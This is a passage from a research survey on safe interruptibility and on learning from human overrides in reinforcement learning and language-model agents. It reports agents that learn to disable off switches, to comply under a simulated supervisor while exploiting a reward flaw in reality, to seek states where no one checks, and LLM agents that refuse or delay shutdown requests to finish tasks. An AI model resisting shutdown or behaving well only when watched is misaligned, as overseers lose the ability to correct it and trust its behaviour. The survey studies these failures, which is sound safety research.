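An agent can also adapt to overrides of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob never overrides his own car, but it learns to tailgate because the penalty for driving too close is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. Adam is then afraid to brake even when snow makes it necessary to slow down.

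When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so there may be no single optimum for them to reach. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore propose a different standard, *dynamic safe interruptibility*. It requires that agents keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely, and that overrides not affect what they learn from each attempt. Q-learning meets this standard if every agent observes the actions of all the others, but not if each sees only its own.

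A matching game illustrates the failure. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and chooses 0 only in random experiments, 10% of the time. When the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward 10% of the time. If somebody now forces the second agent to play 1 in nine rounds out of ten, the first agent earns the reward only 1% of the time. It can't see the overrides, so its estimate of how much its own action earns comes to depend on how often somebody overrides its partner.

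El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signalling to every agent when any of them has been overridden, so that all can discard that step. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding data can also do harm. For example, if the software deleted every step that led to a certain state, the agent would treat that state as unreachable. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that an override depends on the situation and the chosen actions but never on their outcome. A human supervisor who waits to see how a manoeuvre turns out before grabbing the wheel would break that assumption.

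### The modified-action model

All these results cover overrides that temporarily switch an agent to another policy. Langlois and Everitt study a wider class. They define a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which is a *Markov decision process* (the standard description of a learning problem) with an added function, P(a | π, s), that gives the probabilities of the executed actions.

P can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other situations. The model therefore covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity before letting it act. It also covers changes that nobody intends as supervision, such as a worn-out motor that no longer carries out commands reliably.

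Learning algorithms aim at several objectives, which all lead to the same policy when the agent executes its own choices. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives lead to different policies when something modifies those choices.

The most direct objective is to maximise total reward. *Evolution strategies* do this by trying many variants of a policy and favouring those that score well. Since overrides change the scores, the resulting policy adapts fully to them.

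Q-learning aims at a different condition, known as Bellman optimality:

Q(s, a) = reward + discount factor × average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′)

P appears nowhere in this equation, so its solution can't depend on overrides. The agent learns the policy that would be best if nothing ever modified its actions. This generalises Orseau and Armstrong's result, but it still requires the agent to execute every action infinitely often.

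Sarsa's objective replaces the highest value in that equation with the value of the next action. In a modified-action process, "the next action" can mean either an action drawn from the agent's own policy or the action executed in the environment. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action drawn from the policy, works like Safe Sarsa, and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the executed action and adapts to overrides.

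How an algorithm responds to overrides therefore depends on whether they enter the quantity it estimates or optimises, not on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, and so are evolution strategies, yet they lead to three different kinds of behaviour.

An agent can adapt to overrides in two ways. It can steer towards situations where overrides are less likely, by hiding or by disabling a switch, much as the Road Runner agent waited in the corner where its Blocker missed the danger. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor has no reason to intervene, which may mean behaving well or only appearing to. Maximising total reward can produce both kinds of adaptation. Empirical Sarsa produces only the first, because it accounts for overrides of future actions but not of the action it is choosing now.

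Empirical Sarsa may also never converge. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which an override occurs only if the policy chooses a particular action with probability 1. That action looks best until the policy fully commits to it, when the override makes it look bad.

### Four algorithms in three tests

Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, both versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy in three small environments. In the one they designed, *Simulation-Oversight*, the agent first chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, but 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation.

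Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. Doing the task honestly in both places would earn the agent an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

The other two tests adapt environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the off-switch environment, a robot has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal that gives a reward of 50, and each step subtracts 1. When it enters one cell, it has a 50% chance of being held there until the episode ends. It can prevent this by first taking a longer path to a button that disables the off switch. In the whisky environment, a flask on the way to a pot of gold gives a small reward, but the agent moves mostly at random after drinking it.

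The table gives the policies that the four algorithms learned. The average rewards follow from the rules of Simulation-Oversight.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
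| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

In Simulation-Oversight, each algorithm's learned policy was the same in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit and were caught almost every time. The software recorded the penalty of −3 under "abort", the executed action, so the value of "exploit" stayed at 3. Both algorithms behaved as intended early in training, then switched to a policy that earned far less reward. Empirical Sarsa also kept trying to exploit, but it learned that choosing reality usually led to an abort, so it chose the simulation, where nobody checks.

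The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. The effect is deceptive, though the method doesn't require the agent to represent the supervisor. It needed far more training than the others to find this policy, but it then earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring Q-learning agent arguably preferable, because its failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. That seems right as long as the supervisor catches every attempt. If the supervisor leaves, the Q-learning agent exploits the flaw just as the evolution strategy does.

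The off-switch results fit the theory, except that Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate that kept individual runs alternating between strategies.

Leike and colleagues had earlier found the same division with neural networks. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to disable the switch, while Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, ignored it. Rainbow ignored the switch only after they changed its software to record the action the robot executed when overridden ("up") instead of the one it had proposed ("left"). A developer could easily get this detail wrong and lose the property that the theory predicts.

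### The cost of ignoring overrides

No algorithm in the table avoids both disabling the off switch and drinking the whisky. Each one either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them, and a supervisor's override is mathematically the same kind of change as a random move caused by the whisky. Q-learning values the position after the whisky as if the agent could walk straight to the gold, although most of its moves from there will be random. A robot trained this way would ignore its supervisor's interruptions when learning, as intended, but it would also ignore the damage that a certain manoeuvre does to its motors.

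Langlois and Everitt describe a solution that depends on which action the software records. When a supervisor overrides the agent, the software should record the executed action, so that Q-learning ignores the override. When damage changes the agent's actions, the software should record the proposed action and treat the change as part of how the world works. The drunk agent then finds that proposing "right" often doesn't take it to the right, and learns to avoid the flask. The robot at the stairwell learned to value swerving because its software also recorded the proposed action. Recording the proposed action is correct when the change is permanent, but a mistake when the change comes from a temporary supervisor.

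The designer has to know beforehand which modifications belong to which group. The method also fails if the modification depends on more than what the policy would do in the current state. In Simulation-Oversight, for instance, the supervisor's response to an action in reality depends on what the agent would do in the simulation, so recording the proposed action wouldn't be enough.

Some common refinements of Q-learning also weaken the distinction between ignoring overrides and adapting to them. Rainbow, for example, normally adds up the rewards of several successive steps before making an update. Leike and colleagues had to switch this feature off because, with three-step updates, each update included some of the agent's drunken moves and the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The same feature would presumably make an agent more sensitive to overrides, so knowing that a system uses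 Q-learning isn't enough to predict how it will respond to them.

### Policy-gradient training and large models

The convergence proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for every state and action. There is little evidence on agents that must generalise between states. In *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Möhn tested both methods on a cart that balances a pole, interrupting them whenever the cart moved too far to the right. The interrupted learners seemed to stay further to the left, but repeated runs gave conflicting results and Möhn withdrew the conclusion. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect a separate problem with neural networks, which may overfit to the situations that overrides push them into.

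Large language models raise a more basic question, since developers usually train them by another method. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) contrasts value-based methods such as Q-learning with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. According to *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), policy-gradient algorithms are the de facto standard for training language models to reason. They change the policy in the direction

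average of the sum, over all steps, of ∇ log π(a | s) × A

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the network that makes action a more likely, and A, the *advantage*, measures how much better things went than expected. Orseau and Armstrong said in 2016 that it was unclear whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

When a supervisor overrides the agent, a in the formula could mean either the action the agent proposed or the action that was executed. Using the proposed action credits the agent with what the supervisor did. Using the executed action avoids this, but the formula assumes that actions come from the agent's own policy, and this action came from the supervisor.

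Langlois and Everitt ran one small test of REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. The agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment then modified its choice to favour whichever actions the agent had made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best two and earned −0.54, less than any other algorithm. It neither ignored the modification nor adapted to it successfully, and Langlois and Everitt left explaining its behaviour precisely to later work. No human supervisor behaves like this environment, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that policy-gradient methods will follow one of the patterns in the table.

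Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a current training method, has an agent make several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the stairwell robot makes eight attempts, four through the corridor and four by the detour, and the supervisor sends it back on two of the corridor attempts. Using the earlier values, the corridor attempts score 8, 8, −1 and −1, and the detour attempts score 5 each. The group's average is 4.25, the corridor's is 3.5 and the detour's is 5. On balance, training makes the robot less likely to take the corridor, which suggests that it would learn to avoid its supervisor, as it does under Sarsa.

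A developer could discard the two overridden attempts. The remaining six average 6, so training now favours the corridor. But if the supervisor intervened because the robot was about to swerve, the developer has discarded all the evidence of danger, and the corridor looks safer than it is.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies the modified-action model to a policy-gradient method. The team used PPO to train simulated drones to reach a destination through moving traffic, while another controller sometimes took over the steering. Their software sets the advantage to zero for overridden steps, so the drone gets neither credit nor blame for a proposal it never carried out. It still uses those steps to train the *critic*, which predicts future reward.

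This solves the problem of crediting the wrong action, but it probably doesn't make the drone indifferent to overrides. The critic learns to predict reward with the overrides included, so it still rates a turn that leads to an override that reduces reward lower than one that avoids it. The experiments don't show whether the drones would exploit this, because the training software scheduled overrides at random times and the drones couldn't influence them.

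In the experiments, a standard drone that got control back after an override was more likely to collide than if there had been no override. These drones have a memory that summarises what they have observed, which they need because their view of the traffic is incomplete. The memory continues to update during an override, while someone else flies. Conrad and colleagues gave the network two extra inputs, a flag for overridden steps and the action the drone itself had proposed, and tried three ways of combining these with the memory. The best of them cut collisions after an override by 74% compared with a standard drone that had trained with the same overrides. Indifference of the kind Orseau and Armstrong define wouldn't have prevented those collisions, because a drone with no incentive to avoid overrides can still lose track of the traffic during one.

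*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used GRPO, a policy-gradient method, to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the gridworlds. It also tracked a hidden score for safe behaviour, and it attributes the gap between the training reward and this score to the training rather than to the original models. Policy-gradient training can therefore make a language model's behaviour diverge from what its designers want, even in a tiny grid. This problem is broader than adapting to overrides, but an incentive to avoid a supervisor would act through the same kind of training.

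*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested finished models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of software agents at work and collecting 63,000 responses from seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the refusals and delays came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models gave finishing the task first as their reason.

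The study can't establish that this is Empirical Sarsa's behaviour on a larger scale, with models that have learned to protect their reward from interruption. Biyani and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without overrides, and a model might put its task first because its training rewarded finished tasks. Trust in the shutdown request also had a large effect. When the researchers removed the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23.0%. In another test, they hid false shutdown requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Qwen in none.

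These agents also differ from the warehouse robot because a shutdown request in a language model's context is part of the environment, and the model decides what to do about it. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs instead treat the override as separate from the environment, so that it replaces the agent's action whatever the agent had chosen. The Singapore Consensus advises developers to build override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, which would restore the arrangement the proofs assume. Developers would still have to decide what the training software records when someone uses these mechanisms.

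## Treating an override as a penalty to be avoided

The simplest way for training software to record an override is as a reward of −1. Saunders and colleagues added a penalty like this to an Atari agent's game score, and the agent still learned how to play from the score. Many robots have no such score, because nobody has a formula for how well a cloth has been unfolded or a pavement navigated. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used a robot that drove along pavements while a person stood ready to switch off its autonomy. They trained a neural network to predict which actions would make the person do so, and the robot chose actions that avoided this.

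Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, turned the idea into a general algorithm in which the override is the only source of reward. (The name stands for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback".) It repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts while a supervisor watches. The supervisor can take over for a few steps and then hand back control.
2. The software gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each override and 0 to all other steps.
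3. An off-policy learning algorithm trains the agent on everything recorded so far, including the supervisor's steps.

The penalty also lowers the value of the actions that led up to the override, though discounting makes the effect smaller at each earlier step. The agent learns to avoid situations that end in an override. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, but one penalized for the override should learn not to get so close.

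Although the algorithm is off-policy, this agent isn't indifferent to its supervisor, because overrides now lower its reward and avoiding them is its only objective.

### Why the supervisor need not be good at the task

A supervisor can penalise or block bad actions without knowing the best one. Luo and colleagues therefore model the supervisor as two policies. One determines how the supervisor acts after taking over. The other, which may be much better, supplies the action values the supervisor uses to judge the robot.

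In their simulations, the supervisor usually steps in when

value of the supervisor's own action > value of the agent's action + δ

where δ is a tolerance and the judging policy supplies both values. If this condition holds, the supervisor overrides with a probability of about 0.95, and otherwise with a probability of about 0.05. Suppose that a clumsy supervisor at the stairwell can only halt the robot, which is worth 3, and that δ is 2. Swerving is worth −50, so the supervisor will almost certainly override it. Going straight is worth 10, so the supervisor will usually allow it, although they couldn't have steered the robot through themselves.

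The table shows Luo and colleagues' results with very poor supervisors. It compares RLIF with HG-DAgger, which trains the agent to copy the supervisor's corrections. For the two walking robots, a reference expert scores 100. For the robot hand, which has to turn a pen, the learners' figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, overriding bad actions | RLIF, overriding at random | HG-DAgger |
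|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

The agent that copied a poor supervisor also performed poorly, while RLIF did far better than the supervisor. Overrides at random times from equally poor supervisors led to much worse results, so the timing mattered.

Besides the overrides, each RLIF agent had 10 to 50 recordings of expert behaviour to learn from at the start, with a reward of 0 at every step. Just imitating these recordings gave scores of 44 on Walker2d and 65 on Hopper. This may be why RLIF still reached 75 on Hopper with overrides that carried no information about the task.

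Another experiment on Walker2d varied the supervisor's skill and judgement separately. A supervisor with a skill level of about 20 and excellent judgement produced an agent that scored 103. The same supervisor produced one that scored 34 when their judgement was based on a policy at level 10. A highly skilled supervisor with that poor judgement produced agents that averaged 79, but scores varied enormously between runs. RLIF thus depends more on how well the supervisor can tell when the agent is doing the task badly than on how well they can do it themselves.

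Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ smaller of the two supervisor policies' shortfalls + δ × ε / (1 − discount factor)

Here ε is the share of situations in which the learned policy chooses differently from whichever of the supervisor's two policies it disagrees with more. Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the judging policy 95 and the acting policy 20, with δ = 1, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The last term is then 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, so the learned policy is worth at least 100 − 5 − 10 = 85. The corresponding lower bound for copying the supervisor is only 100 − 80 − 10 = 10.

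If δ is 10 instead of 1, the last term grows to 100 and the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that, in every situation, the supervisor is likely to object to any action more than δ worse than what either of their policies would choose. That is a lot to expect of someone who is mainly there to prevent accidents.

The method did work with a real person. An operator used a 3D mouse to supervise a robot arm learning to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets, the robot succeeded in all 20 test trials. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, its success rate reached 95% after seven rounds. On both tasks, the operator stepped in whenever the robot seemed to be doing poorly, not only when it was about to break something.

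### When hovering is as good as landing

Suppose a simulated spacecraft has to land on the moon, and the supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The designers value a gentle landing at 100 points, a crash at −100, and hovering forever at 0. Under RLIF, the agent never receives these scores. It receives −1 for a dangerous descent, because the supervisor stops it, and 0 for either a gentle landing or hovering, because neither gives the supervisor a reason to step in.

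Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, ran this experiment in Lunar Lander, a standard test environment, with a program as the supervisor. RLIF learned to avoid overrides by staying away from the ground.

The reward gives the agent no reason to prefer landing, and during training it probably favours hovering. If a half-trained lander approaches the ground safely seven times in ten, each attempt brings an average penalty of 0.3, while hovering brings none. The agent may give up on landing before it has learned how. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of adapting to overrides, and a lander that hovers is using one of them, moving to where overrides are unlikely. It can do this even if there is no off switch to disable or blind spot to hide in.

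To describe the problem in general, Pronovost and colleagues represent each policy by how the agent divides its time. Let d(s, a) be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the agent spends taking action a in state s. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor overrides this action in this state. The policy's override rate is

I(d) = sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

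If the agent spends twice as much time on an action, that action contributes twice as much to the sum, so the rate is a linear function of d. The possible values of d form a *polytope*, a flat-sided solid, usually in far more than three dimensions. Minimising a linear function over it is like putting the solid on a table and seeing where it touches. If it rests on a corner, there is only one way to get the fewest overrides, but if it rests on an edge or a whole side, there are infinitely many. These also include a lander that tosses a coin to decide between landing and hovering.

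Removing the actions that the supervisor overrides isn't enough to find the set. Switching off the engine at high altitude may not trigger an override, but no policy in the set switches it off if the lander would then be bound to reach the ground too fast.

*Informativeness* is how tightly the supervisor's overrides narrow behaviour down to doing the task well. Pronovost and colleagues measure it by the gap

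largest value of the sum over s and a of (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) × r*(s, a), for any d and d′ in D-min

where D-min is the set of policies with the fewest overrides and r* is the true reward. In words, it is the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies in that set. A small gap means that the overrides are informative, because an agent that avoids them must be doing nearly as well as any other agent that avoids them. For the lander the gap is large, since both landing and hovering are in the set.

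At one extreme, the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one:

φ(s, a) = 1 if a ≠ π*(s), and 0 otherwise

where π* is the best policy. Only π* then avoids all overrides, so the gap is 0 and avoiding overrides is the same as doing the task perfectly. At the other extreme, the supervisor stops one bad action in one state and nothing else:

φ(s, a) = 1 if s is the bad state and a is the bad action, and 0 otherwise

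A supervisor who only prevents the swerve at the stairwell is close to this extreme, because a robot can avoid overrides by staying in the mail room as well as by delivering parcels. The Atari Blockers were similar, since a rule against shooting one's own barriers doesn't teach an agent to play Space Invaders. This limitation was acceptable because the agent learned the rest from the game score.

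Most supervisors fall between the extremes, depending on their tolerance. *RLIF* proves in an appendix that every policy that is optimal at one tolerance remains optimal at a higher one. A more tolerant supervisor therefore leaves the agent at least as many policies that avoid the penalty equally well, usually including some that are worse at the task.

The learning algorithm used in RLIF breaks the tie between policies by giving a small bonus for *entropy*, which means varying one's actions, because this helps exploration. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the bonus becomes very small, the agent chooses the policy that varies its actions most among those with the fewest overrides. This is the policy it would learn if the true task reward were zero everywhere. They also show that too large a bonus can raise the override rate.

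A low number of overrides is therefore evidence of acceptable behaviour only if the supervisor would have overridden unacceptable behaviour. If the supervisor watches only for fast descents, a log with no overrides rules out fast descents but provides no evidence that the lander has ever landed.

### Staying close to a prior policy

Developers rarely start from nothing. They often have a *prior policy*, for example one trained to imitate recorded demonstrations, that can partly do the task. *MEReQ* (2024) starts from such a policy and uses overrides to infer which part of the reward it is missing. Pronovost and colleagues keep the simple penalty of −1 and use the prior policy to break the tie. Their method, *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning* (RIFT), maximises the discounted sum of

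−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀)

at each step. D(π, π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in that state have moved from those of the prior policy π₀. It is 0 if they are the same. The weight ω is small, so that avoiding an override matters more than resembling the prior policy.

Suppose that at a certain height, the prior policy descends with probability 0.6 and hovers with probability 0.05. A new policy that always descends there has a divergence of −log 0.6 = 0.5, and one that always hovers has a divergence of −log 0.05 = 3.0. If ω is 0.001, the penalty for hovering is 0.0025 larger per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about 0.25 over an endless flight. The agent will therefore choose a gentle descent over hovering, but it won't incur a certain and immediate override, which has a penalty of 1, just to resemble the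 prior policy.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective has a lower override rate than the prior policy, unless the prior policy already had the lowest possible rate. The proof does not guarantee that the agent also does the task better, which depends on what the prior policy knows about the task. They also prove that no tie-breaking rule works for every task. If at least two ways of behaving share the lowest override rate, then whichever one the rule selects, another would have been better under some reward.

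The way the software treats an override can upset the balance between the two terms. If it tells the learning algorithm that nothing follows the override, the agent loses all its future reward in addition to the penalty. This choice seems natural because an override in these experiments is an emergency stop that ends the run. Suppose the penalty is −1, the next state is worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The step before the override is then worth −1 if the software treats the stop as final, and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if it treats the stop as a break in the recording.

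Pronovost and colleagues set the override penalty to zero and let the software treat stops as final. The agent should have kept to its prior policy, but it learned to put avoiding overrides above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. Treating stops as final can therefore penalize overrides severely even when the developer assigns no penalty.

### Results with weak, late and mistaken overrides

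In most of their tests, Pronovost and colleagues simulated a supervisor who knows the true action values and stops the agent when its action is worse than the best one by more than a threshold B. Lowering B makes the overrides more informative. They used thresholds of 1, 3 and 5 on Lunar Lander and ran similar tests on two simulated walking robots. Their version of RLIF is the same software with ω set to 0, so the comparison measures the effect of staying close to the prior policy.

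RLIF did well when the overrides were highly informative and got worse as they became less informative. RIFT improved on the prior policy across that range, and its lead over RLIF was largest when the overrides were weak and the prior policy was good. In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a two-legged runner, RLIF's policy bounced and moved forward slowly, while RIFT's ran faster.

They then made the supervisor slow or unreliable. The table gives a selection of the success rates, which they measured with no supervisor present.

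| Supervisor's behaviour | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts at once | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of bad actions | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of bad actions | 20% | 95% |
| Raises a false alarm in 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| Raises a false alarm in 95% of runs | 38% | 85% |
| Raises a false alarm in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

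RLIF's figures are uncertain by around 20 percentage points in most rows, so small differences between them mean little, but the collapse with a delay of 32 steps is clear. With that delay, the penalty falls on an action that may have had nothing to do with the mistake, and RLIF has no other information to learn from.

Missed overrides do less damage to RIFT than false alarms. If the supervisor misses 80% of bad actions, the average penalty for a bad action shrinks from 1 to 0.2, which is still enough to discourage it. A false alarm ends the run, so the agent can't learn from what would have come next. When 99% of runs contain a false alarm, the agent hardly ever reaches the end of a landing, and RIFT's advantage disappears.

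Pronovost and colleagues also programmed supervisors to follow simple physical rules, like the limit on descent speed near the ground. With these supervisors, RIFT learned to land, while RLIF stayed in the air. One version of the rule was so strict that it ruled out the expert's own landing speed. RIFT adapted by approaching more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and it sometimes circled back for a second attempt when the first failed. Nobody had demonstrated either behaviour, so staying close to the prior policy did not limit the agent to copying it.

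RIFT failed in some runs where the supervisor's rule covered only horizontal motion. The lander crashed into the ground, which the supervisor had no rule against. A prior policy can make up for some of the supervisor's missing objections, but only if the policy is good at that part of the task.

Pronovost and colleagues used their theory to construct a case in which RIFT shouldn't help. They trained a prior policy from scratch using only the override penalty. This policy completed the task in nearly half of all attempts, but it contained no information that the overrides didn't already provide. As predicted, further training with RIFT left its success rate almost unchanged. For the same reason, a prior policy that picks every action with equal probability turns RIFT into RLIF. A developer can't judge a prior policy by its success rate alone, because its value to RIFT depends on whether it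 learned about the task from a source other than the overrides.

The method needs little tuning. Values of ω that differed by a factor of ten or more gave nearly the same performance. The best value was smaller when the overrides were more informative and less was left for the prior policy to decide.

### From simulated supervisors to real ones

All of these supervisors were programs. Pronovost and colleagues argue that programs suit a test of the theory because nobody can set a person's tolerance to exactly 3. They leave experiments with people to later work.

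Results may differ with human supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated robot-arm tasks. RLIF failed to learn either task within the limits of 8,000 steps for one and 12,000 for the other. The researchers then repeated the comparison with two kinds of simulated supervisor. The first kind reacts to how bad a single action is, like the supervisors in *RLIF* and most of the RIFT tests, and the six methods ranked differently under it than under the real people. The ranking matched when the simulated supervisors reacted to a lack of recent progress instead. RIFT was not among the six methods, so how it would do with human supervisors is still unknown.

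People tend to step in when progress stalls, so a person would probably lose patience with a lander that hovers for ever and override it, which could help by penalising the hovering. But the −1 would fall on whatever the lander was doing when the person stepped in. People are also inconsistent about when they step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators the same videos of robot failures five times each, and more than half of the moments they marked for stepping in differed by over a third of a second.

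Zhang and colleagues respond by estimating a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average, and choosing actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. They also restore a reward for the task, giving +10 for success alongside the −1 for the step before an override. Ignoring discounting, a lander trained this way would get 0 for hovering and 9 for landing after one override, so the two no longer tie. They report a task success rate 22% higher than RLIF's.

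Other recent systems make the penalty even smaller. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to correct the actions of a fixed prior policy. The robot receives a reward of 10 for success and loses 2 for failure. An override subtracts 0.05 from the reward for the step before it, 0.03 for the step before that and 0.018 for the one before that, and only the first two overrides in an attempt count. The total override penalty in an attempt can't exceed about 0.2, so the robot never gains by giving up on the task to avoid being overridden.

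Even this small penalty helped. In the easier of two peg-insertion tasks, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without the part of the method that copies the human's actions, it reached only 20% in the same time. When the supervisor's corrections are good enough to copy, the penalty seems to be less valuable than copying them.

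In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the penalty before an override happens. They train a model to predict whether the operator of a robot hand is about to take over, and the hand learns to avoid actions with a high predicted probability of a takeover. They keep this prediction out of the reward so that an operator's habits don't distort the robot's estimates of each action's value for the task.

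Their operator followed a fixed rule, taking over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace. Under this rule, a hand that never picked anything up would draw no overrides, so a fall in overrides alone would be weak evidence that the hand had learned the task. Yin and colleagues therefore tested each policy with the takeover pedal switched off. On a task where the hand had to pull open a drawer, the operator controlled 1.8% of the steps late in training, compared with 11.3% for a similar method without the predictive model. Working alone, the hand opened the drawer in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 for the other method. With one operator and one training run per method, these results are only suggestive, but the hand had not reduced its overrides by leaving the drawer shut.

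## Learning from what the supervisor does after taking over

Penalizing an agent for an override uses only the moment when the supervisor stepped in. The agent can also learn from a recording of what the supervisor did after taking over, most simply by copying those actions.

### Why corrections can teach more than demonstrations

Engineers trained robots to copy people long before they used takeovers for it. In *behavioural cloning*, a person does the task, and a network learns to predict the person's actions from the robot's sensor data. In driving, for example, a good driver stays near the middle of the lane for the whole recording, so the network learns what to do there. When the network later drives alone, a small steering error sends the car towards the edge of the lane, where the network has no examples and makes more errors.

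Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, and a run lasts T steps. Each step may bring the first mistake, and every later step may then go wrong as well, so the expected number of mistakes can reach

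T² × ε

With one mistake per 1,000 steps and a run of 500 steps, that is 250 mistakes, or half the run.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert does the task, and the software trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner runs this policy, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action they would have taken.
3. The software adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.

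The expected extra cost is then at most about

u × T × ε

where u is the most that a single mistake can cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert needs four steps to bring a drifting car back to its lane, u is about 4, and the same run has 4 × 500 × 0.001 = 2 mistakes instead of 250.

The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because its ε is the error rate in the situations the learner gets into, which are more varied and probably harder to learn. The gain disappears if even the expert can't undo the mistake, such as when a robot has fallen down the stairs, because u can then be as large as T. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the bounds depend on several assumptions and don't guarantee any level of performance with limited data.

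Still, the bound explains why an expert's advice on the learner's own mistakes can help more than another hour of the expert's good driving. The advice covers situations that the learner will meet but the expert, driving alone, never would. People also tend to take over in the hard parts of a task. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that in robot manipulation, people usually step in when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. The recording then shows where the bottleneck is and how to get past it.

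### Giving the person the wheel

DAgger puts a human expert in an unnatural situation. In its simplest form, the person turns a steering wheel that isn't connected to anything while the learner drives. In another version, a weighted random choice at every step decides whose action the car carries out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that both versions spoil the labels, because people steer by feeling how the car responds. When control switches back and forth, the car seems to lag, and the person overcorrects.

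In HG-DAgger, the human-gated form of DAgger, a person watches the car drive, takes over when they consider the situation unsafe, and keeps full control until they choose to hand it back. The software records the person's actions only during these recoveries and adds them to the training data.

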